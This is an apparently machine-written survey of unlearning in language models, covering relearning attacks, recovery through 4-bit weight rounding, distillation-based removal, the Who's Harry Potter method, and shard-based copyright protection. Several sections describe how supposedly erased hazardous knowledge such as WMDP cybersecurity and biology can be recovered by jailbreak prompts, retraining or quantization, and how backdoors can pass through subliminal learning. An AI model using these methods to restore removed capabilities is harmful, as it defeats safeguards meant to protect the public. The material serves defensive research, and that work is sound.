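*DUET* (2026) tests a simple case of this. The teacher is a language model with a prompt that makes it refuse questions about Harry Potter. On 500 such questions, the prompt lowers the model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but an instruction that reverses the prompt raises it to 37.6. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's refusals keeps a low score with or without that instruction, because it has no prompt to reverse. However, a model that refuses to answer a question can still have the answer in its weights.

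### Fine-tuning can mask too

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small data set. To make models polite, developers often fine-tune them on examples of answers that people preferred. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how this preference training affects toxicity. Sondej, Yang and colleagues cite that work in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) as evidence that preference training changes the weights only slightly, hiding unwanted knowledge instead of removing it.

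Most unlearning methods are also forms of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger designed a strict relearning test for them in 2024, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The test divides the forget set, the material to be unlearned, into two parts that share as little information as possible. After making the model unlearn both parts, researchers retrain it on 80% of the material and ask it about the other 20%. The retraining material doesn't contain those answers, so a model that had lost them should still have to guess. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

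The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on four-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25%. The untreated model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
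| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a random pattern, and MLP Breaking makes the output of certain layers unlike the original. Both bring accuracy close to guessing, but relearning reverses most of the effect. After MLP Breaking, relearning on text that doesn't contain the answers restores 94% of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity.

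### Making relearning harder

Xiao and colleagues trace the quick recovery to the directions in which training changes the model's activity. A layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning mostly shifts activity along these main directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that shift. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that relearning reverses along one direction is about

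1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

Their method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes the main directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to use the minor ones. CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, filters out main directions later, when training computes the change to each weight. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in the table. Adding MCU alone to MLP Breaking lowered relearned accuracy on cybersecurity only from 55.8% to 52.0%, but adding both lowered it to 31.6%. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

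The remaining gap above the 25% guessing rate is small enough that the method may have removed most of the knowledge, at least as far as this kind of training can detect. The guessing rate is the closest available standard because there is no retrained model for comparison.

Sondej and colleagues make relearning part of the unlearning process. Their method repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set, and uses the copy to work out how the original's weights should change. It then discards any change that would harm performance on the retain set. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the relevant parts of the network, after which training can no longer locate and erase them. Training the copy reactivates those parts. The method did 40% better than TAR, the strongest earlier method, on models of up to one billion parameters. They acknowledge that it may still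 only make the capability harder to recover, and suggest Deeb and Roger's test to find out.

### When rounding brings the answers back

Rounding a model's weights can bring back unlearned material even without further training. To save memory, providers often store each weight with 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between neighboring values, the old and new weights will often round to the same value.

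Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this in *QUAIL* with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the MUSE news articles. The unlearning method, GradDiff, changed the average weight by only 0.00003.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, 16 bits | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| Untreated, 4 bits | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Treated, 16 bits | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
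| Treated, 4 bits | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

Rounding the weights brought back much of the forgotten text, along with nearly everything the model had known about the retained articles before unlearning destroyed that knowledge. The example shows how easily rounding can undo a weight change, but unlearning had not worked well in this model even before rounding. Mishra and Mehreen propose an extra training loss to make the changes survive rounding. In their results, it helped very little at 4 bits, where the lowest verbatim score was 24.2.

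In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a smaller effect on four-choice biology questions. Rounding to 4 bits raised the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient-based methods by about 5 to 7 percentage points. They estimate that when unlearning is spread over all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, it can change each weight by only about 1/400 of the smallest step between stored values. Their method therefore trains only the layers that contribute most to the forgotten answers, about 3% of the parameters, and then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. With it, rounding lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by another 4 points.

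Other 2026 methods also withstand rounding fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but brought back nothing from the Harry Potter books. Developers can thus largely fix this weakness by making larger or better-placed changes to the weights. But withstanding rounding is a much lower standard than withstanding relearning, because rounding doesn't require any of the forgotten material.

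### Same outputs, different starting weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) worked with models small enough to retrain from scratch in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, and used a retrained model as the teacher. This ruled out the explanation that all these methods fail the relearning test only because they imitate the retrained model badly.

In the language experiment, the forget set was Korean text. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean. The retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English. The arithmetic experiment used 300-million-parameter models. The original was trained on ordinary English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division exercises, written as equations and as short word problems, such as adding up two children's marbles. For the retrained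 model, more English text replaced the multiplication and division exercises.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the retrained model's next-token probabilities on both the forgotten and the retained kinds of text. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. For both, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the retrained model fell close to zero, so it would have been almost impossible to tell the students from that model by their outputs alone.

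The relearning test trained each model for 500 steps on the forgotten material, either about 8 million tokens of Korean (less than 1% of what the original model had seen) or about 2 million tokens of arithmetic data. The researchers tried ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At each point in training, they used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most of the forgotten ability, so a model could not seem resistant just because of a poorly chosen rate.

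The student that started from the original weights relearned quickly in both experiments. The one that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same speed as the retrained model. Both students had the same teacher and distillation data, so the difference must come from what was left in the original weights. Distillation probably changes weights only as far as it needs to match the outputs. It can leave the computation for reading Korean largely intact and alter a later step that would have used the result.

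This result limits what output arithmetic can achieve through distillation. At best, a combined system gives exactly the retrained model's probabilities, as in the ideal cases that Suriyakumar and colleagues worked out. In this experiment the teacher was the retrained model itself, and a student that started from the original weights still kept the ability after learning to match it. Better auxiliary models or a better steering strength would not change that.

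The experiments cover broad abilities that took up a large part of the training data, in models far smaller than the ones people use. Recalling a single address probably depends on much less of the network. Training might overwrite the address more completely, or it might only redirect the few connections that lead to it, and these experiments can't show which.

### Starting again from random or damaged weights

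Developers seldom have a retrained model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried imperfect teachers. They suppressed the unwanted ability in the original model with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. One such method, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the forget set, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3% in only ten training steps. Accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

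The suppressed models relearned quickly, but their students did so much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. Resistance to relearning also depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the retained ones, and its student was less resistant than the others.

Distilling into random weights takes about as much compute as training a new model. Its main advantage is that developers need to label only a small sample of the unwanted material, less than 0.01% of the training data in these experiments, whereas retraining would require them to find all of it. This matters much more for rudeness, which can turn up anywhere, than for an address that appears on a few known pages.

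To reduce the cost, the researchers developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), which damages the suppressed model's weights without erasing them entirely:

starting weights = (1 − λ) × suppressed weights + λβ × random noise

The number λ (α in the paper) sets how much of the suppressed model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. At λ = 0 the student starts as the suppressed model, and at λ = β = 1 it starts from random weights. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and then shifts by 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then repairs the damage, with the undamaged suppressed model as the teacher. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the training data once.

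A larger λ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, even λ = 0.2 noticeably improved resistance, which grew roughly in proportion to the computation spent. Arithmetic needed a λ of at least 0.55. The noise itself mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining.

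That saving may not be enough for a company that can't afford to retrain its model. UNDO is more attractive to developers who already plan to distill a large model into a cheaper one, because they only have to add an unlearning step beforehand.

The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with the WMDP questions, using λ = 0.25 and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack, but the model scored almost 5% lower on a general knowledge test. Some other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

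### Who's Harry Potter

The MUSE tests of Who's Harry Potter subtracted its correction while the model generated text. The original method trains the correction into the weights. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) first train a copy of the base model further on the books. They call this the reinforced model, and it acts as an anti-expert. They then compute

generic logit = base logit − α × max(reinforced logit − base logit, 0)

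This lowers the logits of tokens that further training on the books made more likely and never raises any logits, much like UCS, the one-sided form of UCD. The token with the highest resulting logit becomes a target for fine-tuning the base model.

Subtraction alone gave poor targets in two situations. The first is when the text already mentions the main characters. The base model then gives the next name such a high probability that further training hardly raises its logit, so subtraction barely changes it. The second is when the reinforced model ranks a different character first. If the base model's top prediction is "Ron" and the reinforced model's is "Hermione", the formula lowers the logit for "Hermione" and makes "Ron" even more likely.

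Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second source of targets. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books and an ordinary replacement for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then ran the base model on the altered passages and used its predictions as targets for the original ones. Because the method also relies on these targets, its results are only partly evidence about logit subtraction.

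Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for its original training. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to almost zero in 120 steps. The fine-tuned model also scored 77% lower on Familiarity, the researchers' own measure, in which GPT-4 judges how much a model's continuations reveal about Harry Potter's world.

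Later tests recovered a good deal of knowledge about the books. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions about the books and found some that were fully correct. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues raised Familiarity modestly with two jailbreak prompts, and also by putting a summary or the opening lines of the first book in the prompt. Fine-tuning the treated model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought its Familiarity close to the original Llama 2's.

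That last result is hard to interpret, because 8,000 sentences from the books could teach any model something about Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues gave the same training to the original Llama 2, but they had no comparison model that had not already been trained on the books.

Their trivia questions are better evidence because they involve no new training. The treated model did about as well as the original overall, and slightly better on short-answer questions. Familiarity scores are higher for text full of names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning discouraged, so they missed knowledge that direct questions revealed. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. On easy questions, the classifiers were equally accurate for the treated and original models.

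Tests in other languages have given mixed results. Lynch and colleagues translated their Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the treated model still scored below the original. They consider this limited evidence because the original also did poorly in those languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that direct questions in Russian, such as who Dumbledore is, easily brought out facts after unlearning. Both results are possible if the treated model no longer tends to write in the style of the books but can still identify the characters.

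The method lowered Familiarity more than telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter did. But the treated model also became less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology. In Merchant and Levy's comparison on the invented TOFU authors, the method's aggregate score was 0.56, lower than that of simple gradient ascent.

### Distilled Divergence Decoding

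Merchant and Levy distill a complete combined system instead of using subtraction to choose single target tokens. Their teacher is the base model with two auxiliaries under the linear rule at α = 1.5. The student starts as another copy of the base model, and trains on the forget set until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. These are the TOFU results:

| System | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate |
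|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system (teacher) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Distilled model (student) | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The student performs slightly worse than its teacher but better than every competing method that changes the weights directly. It keeps its new behavior without the auxiliary models. Good settings were harder to find on the news articles, where results varied less smoothly with the learning rate.

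Distillation can also save money. By Merchant and Levy's formula, it becomes cheaper than running the auxiliaries once the system has processed more than

(3N / 2n + 1) × e × d

tokens, where N and n are the sizes of the base model and each auxiliary, e is the number of passes through the forget set, and d is its size in tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and ten passes, that is 130 times the forget set. If the forget set has 40,000 tokens, distillation pays for itself after about 5 million, which a busy assistant would process very quickly.

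Merchant and Levy conclude that distillation is "not simply a bandaid on the final layers". They computed how strongly the distillation loss depends on the weights in each layer, and found that the dependence extended through the whole network. It was greatest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. They also cite the student's good leak@k results, but these concern only its outputs.

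But they measured these gradients before changing any weights. The gradients show where a small change would reduce the loss most, not how far each layer eventually moved or whether that erased the fact. Even large changes in the middle layers could reroute a fact without erasing it. Sadhu and colleagues propose a more direct check that traces the connections producing the answers to be forgotten and compares their contributions before and after treatment. A score near 0 means the old pathway is intact, and a score near 1 means it has largely gone.

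The student's starting point is more worrying than the location of the changes. The student starts from the original weights, so if Lee and colleagues' findings apply here, it will relearn the forgotten authors much faster than the retrained model would. Merchant and Levy report no relearning test, so their results don't show whether this happens.

TOFU would suit such a test. A tester could train the student and the retrained model on 16 of the 20 forgotten authors and then ask about the other four. The authors are invented, so facts about one give almost no information about another. If the student's answers about those four improved much more than the retrained model's, the student must have kept information about them. Merchant and Levy have published their models and code, and Dorna and colleagues' benchmark includes retrained models, so the test would take little extra work.

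The prediction may not always hold. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to make a model that handles images and text forget visual knowledge. Relearning on 20% of the forgotten data raised the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge only from 29.3% to 30.6%. If the distilled model also kept most of its original weights, starting from them doesn't always lead to quick relearning. But Korean and arithmetic are the only cases here with a direct comparison between starting points, and both favor the prediction.

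Rounding the weights to 4 bits may undo less of the distilled model's training. Its learning rate was 0.00004, ten times the rate chosen for NPO in the same comparison and 20 times the rate for gradient ascent. Its weights therefore probably moved further, and rounding is less likely to undo larger changes.

A company that wanted stronger removal could use both approaches by training a student with damaged or random weights to imitate the combined system. Neither paper tests this. The student would have to relearn its general abilities, so all three models would need to run on a large amount of ordinary text. This would take much more compute than training on the forget set alone.

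### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even a student with random weights might inherit a trait that its training data doesn't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher that preferred a certain animal generated data and the researchers filtered out explicit references to the animal. A student trained on the remaining data came to share the preference.

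The data can be as simple as sequences of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used them to pass on preferences among 30 colors, and sometimes the student became more likely to name a related color. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other experiments have transferred capabilities and backdoors.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect for a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. The idea can be sketched in a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. Their outputs on some text then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and d is

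d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any text never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. As the weights move closer, the student can also pick up traits that the text doesn't mention.

The two models probably don't have to start from the same weights, though researchers disagree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the starting weights, the training data, and the models' size and design, and found that subliminal learning didn't require any of them to match. These results outweigh the theoretical argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the starting weights must match because otherwise the student cannot trace the patterns in the data to the same cause. Early experiments did support that argument, since nothing passed between models with independent starting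 weights, and sharing weights may still make the effect stronger.

The risk that a student will learn unwanted material from the combined outputs hardly matters for Merchant and Levy's distilled model, which starts from the original weights and so already contains that material. The risk matters more for a student that starts from random weights. Most of the combined system's output comes from the base model, which still contains the unwanted material, and the student learns from full probabilities, which carry much more information than sampled text.

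Lee and colleagues could detect such a leak only in their experiments with suppressed teachers, which still had the ability in a hidden form. The teacher in their main experiment had never learned Korean. Students that started with random weights relearned much more slowly than the suppressed teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as the retrained model, so probably little of the hidden ability, if any, passed to them. Experiments on preferences and broad skills don't show whether a single memorized fact, such as an address, could pass this way.

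## Combining models trained on separate data

Subtraction and distillation start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Developers who plan ahead can instead split the training data, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' outputs. If the woman's home address appears in only one part, only one model can memorize it, and the company can remove the address by deleting that model.

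### Removal by leaving a model out

Ren and colleagues describe the standard version of this design, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). Developers divide the data into shards that have no documents in common and train one model on each. If someone asks them to delete a page, they can drop the model trained on its shard or retrain only that model without the page.

Each model's weights depend only on its own shard, so the remaining models are the same as if the page had never existed. This removes the address instead of masking it, and the company doesn't have to keep an anti-expert that can produce the address.

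Methods with this guarantee are usually called *exact unlearning*, and *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) lists SISA's drawbacks. With ten shards, retraining one model takes about a tenth of the original computation, but the company has to store ten models, each trained on only a tenth of the data. Using fewer shards gives each model more data but increases the computation needed for each deletion.

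### When another model has learned it too

Deleting one model doesn't help if a page in another shard repeats the address, and such overlaps are hard to find. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that a model completed word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. Models trained without the exact matches still completed about 40% of the sequences, and models trained without exact or partial matches completed about 1%.

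Some of these completions are harmless, since a model can continue a counting sequence it has never seen. In other cases, the data still contained near-duplicates or shorter fragments of the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a near-duplicate of a training text as part of the training data. For the same reason, developers who split their data should keep near-duplicates in one shard. This is easier for copies of a novel than for pages that share an address, because those pages may have nothing else in common.

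### The near-access-free construction

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use separately trained models to prevent copying while all of them stay in use. For a protected work C, they call a model safe if its developers trained it without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y,

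p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

At k = 1, no output can be more than twice as likely as under the safe model, and at k = 10 the limit is about 1,000 times. A model that has never seen a particular novel is so unlikely to write a page of it by accident that the chance would still be tiny after a thousandfold increase.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Two models are enough if each work appears in only one half of the data, because the model trained on the other half is then safe for that work. If q₁ and q₂ are the two models, the combined model is

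p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. As long as the two models overlap enough that Z(x) isn't tiny, an output is likely only if both give it a substantial probability. The minimum is never larger than either model's probability, so p is at most 1/Z(x) times either one. The bound therefore holds for that prompt with k = log₂(1/Z(x)). If the two models agree completely, Z is 1 and k is 0. The more they disagree, the larger k becomes.

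Vyas and colleagues also give a version that replaces the minimum with the geometric mean, √(q₁q₂). This averages the two models' log-probabilities, so it is a weighted sum like those in output arithmetic, but with two positive weights.

Suppose a prompt has four possible continuations. Model 1 has memorized a passage from novel A, and model 2 has memorized one from novel B.

| Continuation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum, rescaled | Geometric mean, rescaled |
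|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from novel A | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Passage from novel B | 0.1% | 40% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| First original sentence | 30% | 30% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Second original sentence | 19.9% | 29.9% | 39.7% | 41.6% |

The minimums add up to 0.501, so k is about 1. The probability of the passage from novel A falls from 50% to 0.2%, twice its probability under the model that wasn't trained on it. The passage is about 19 times as likely under the geometric mean as under the minimum. The geometric mean's guarantee limits only the average divergence from the safe model, so individual outputs can exceed that limit.

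If the company now deletes model 1, novel A is gone, but the probability of the passage from novel B rises from 0.2% to 40% because there is no second model to lower it. A company that wants to be able to delete a model and still prevent copying from the others needs at least three models.

Vyas and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator whose training data contained many copies of two pictures. They used a variant that draws an image from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if that model gives it a much higher probability than either model trained on half the data does. This variant rejected 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. For text, they combined two 350-million-parameter models token by token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone, with a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.2, but they didn't test whether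 it repeated memorized passages.

### Limits of the bound

The bound compares the combined model with a safe model, so it allows any copying the safe model would also do. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, a model that never trained on the poem will repeat it too.

The bound also weakens as a text gets longer if the program combines the models token by token. In the text experiment, k averaged 0.228 per token, or 22.8 over 100 tokens, which allows a text to be about seven million times likelier than under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues point out that an ordinary 100-token text has a probability of about 2⁻³²², so the product is still negligible. But that calculation uses averages over ordinary text, and the two models disagree most on passages that one of them has memorized.

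If a work appears in up to m documents, the developer may need m + 1 shards to ensure that at least one model was not trained on it. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping documents by content or author, but expect the grouping to be approximate.

The bound covers only outputs, and Vyas and colleagues state that a model could satisfy their definition even if its weights encoded the entire training set. As long as the company keeps both models, combining them masks what each has memorized, and under the Munich court's reasoning the company would still be storing copies.

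### CP-Fuse

As with output arithmetic, a program has to combine the models token by token, and the combination can still reproduce passages that one model has memorized. Suppose model 1 has memorized a passage and gives its next token a probability of 99%. Model 2 was not trained on the passage but gives the token 10% because it fits the sentence. If there is only one alternative token, averaging the log-probabilities still gives the memorized token about 77%, so greedy decoding would choose it.

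*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse to fix this. CP-Fuse also adds the models' log-probabilities, but it adjusts the weights as the text grows, giving less weight to whichever model has assigned the text so far a higher probability. After several memorized tokens, model 1 has assigned the text a much higher probability than model 2 has, so CP-Fuse shifts weight to model 2. In the extreme case it uses model 2 alone, and the next memorized token has a probability of only 10%.

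Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, tested this on 7-billion-parameter models. To make each model memorize its training data, they trained it for 50 passes on its own 3,000 examples. They then prompted the system with the beginnings of those examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest 5% of exact matches with the first model's training texts.

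| System | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Equal weights throughout | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 |

The model in the last row is the most useful comparison because it never saw the texts. CP-Fuse nearly matches it on stories but still copies somewhat longer strings of code. The paper reports a more than 25-fold reduction in copying compared with the memorizing models, although the reduction for code is about 21-fold. Quality did not suffer, as CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems on one programming test, compared with 42% to 43% for the separate models. Giving CP-Fuse longer openings of the memorized stories barely increased exact copying.

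This tested memorization severely, but it was an easy test of separation because Abad and colleagues put each example in only one half. They leave real books and songs, and works that appear in both halves, for later research.

### Cohen's criticism

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the near-access-free guarantee and still reproduce a protected work with certainty. Suppose model 1 has memorized a children's book and always responds to a plain description of the book's ideas with the complete text. Model 2 has never seen the book and gives that text a probability of one in a billion. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is one in a billion for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the book with probability 1.

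The bound still holds. Z is one in a billion, so k is about 30, and the bound allows the book to be up to a billion times more likely than it is under model 2. The guarantee doesn't protect the book because k depends on the prompt and can become this large.

Requiring one small k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen constructs a model that stays within this limit but reveals a little of its training data in each answer. As with repeated sampling, a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of the data.

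Both proofs use models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that the method may be useful in practice. Cohen also describes some experimental evidence of failure. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators and found that repeated attempts raised the chance of obtaining a copy from 0.4% to 13.6%, and from 8.5% to 77.4% with specially optimized prompts. Their implementation differed from the original algorithm, so Cohen treats the result as strong but not conclusive evidence.

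Vyas and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper states that the bound means little when the two models hardly overlap. Their rejection method would also behave differently on Cohen's example. Cohen notes that the method sometimes never produces an answer, which a company could treat as a refusal.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users who would have been unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Developers can achieve it with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the model. But the proof requires that at most one training document draws on any given protected work. Cohen thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of documents and hopeless for the data used to train a large model from scratch.

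### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained parts in a single network. The method starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner copies the feedforward network in every layer and trains the copies on private data, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The finished system contains all the owners' copies, and a router selects which ones process each token. Shi and colleagues call the copies "experts", but that word has a different meaning in output arithmetic, so "modules" is clearer here.

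FlexOlmo combines signals from its modules within each layer, whereas output arithmetic and CP-Fuse combine the finished predictions of complete models, so its results are only partial evidence about combining outputs. They are more relevant to removal, because an owner's data affects only that owner's module and its entry in the router. Deleting both leaves the shared layers as they were before the owner took part.

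Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news. The system became worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. The test measured a general skill, so it doesn't show whether the system could still repeat particular articles quoted on Reddit, which had its own module.

Shi and colleagues also tried to extract documents from the mathematics data. They gave each system the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents, sampled ten continuations per document and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the mathematics data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on that data. Combining modules reduced leakage but did not prevent it, and they recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive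 data. They report no extraction rate for FlexOlmo with only the mathematics module deleted, so their results don't show whether the educational or academic modules had learned some of the same documents.

The full FlexOlmo system averaged 52.4 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Averaging the output probabilities of separately trained models also lets owners withdraw, but it scored 47.6. In a smaller experiment with four data sets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a similar network trained on all the data together scored 51.5 using about twice the training computation.

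Later work suggests strict separation limits performance. *DistMoE* (2026) found that routers trained separately in this way are not optimal when the system has to handle all subjects together. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing all the shared layers significantly harms modules trained to follow instructions. Its method also trains the router on examples from every subject. Joint training makes removal less complete, because deleting a module does not undo the changes its owner's data made elsewhere in the system.

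### What it costs, and what it offers an existing model

To use any of these designs for removal, developers have to decide how to divide the data before training begins, so they need to predict which material somebody may later want removed. An address that nobody thought about could be in any shard or in several. Developers also have to train and store more models or modules, and often run several at once. With three active modules, FlexOlmo takes about 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

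Separate training cannot remove anything from a base model that has already learned from all the data, but a separately trained model can help mask what the base model learned. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs an existing model with a small safe one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the program takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, giving the existing model as much weight as a fixed limit on divergence from the safe model allows. It saves any unused divergence allowance for later tokens, and starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt looks like memorized text.

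He and colleagues tested Anchored Decoding on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. CP-Fuse reached 20% with the same pair, but it is designed for two equally capable models. Anchored Decoding slowed generation by only about 10%, although the researchers first had to train the safe model on 169.5 billion tokens. Like output arithmetic, the method only masks what the Llama model has memorized.
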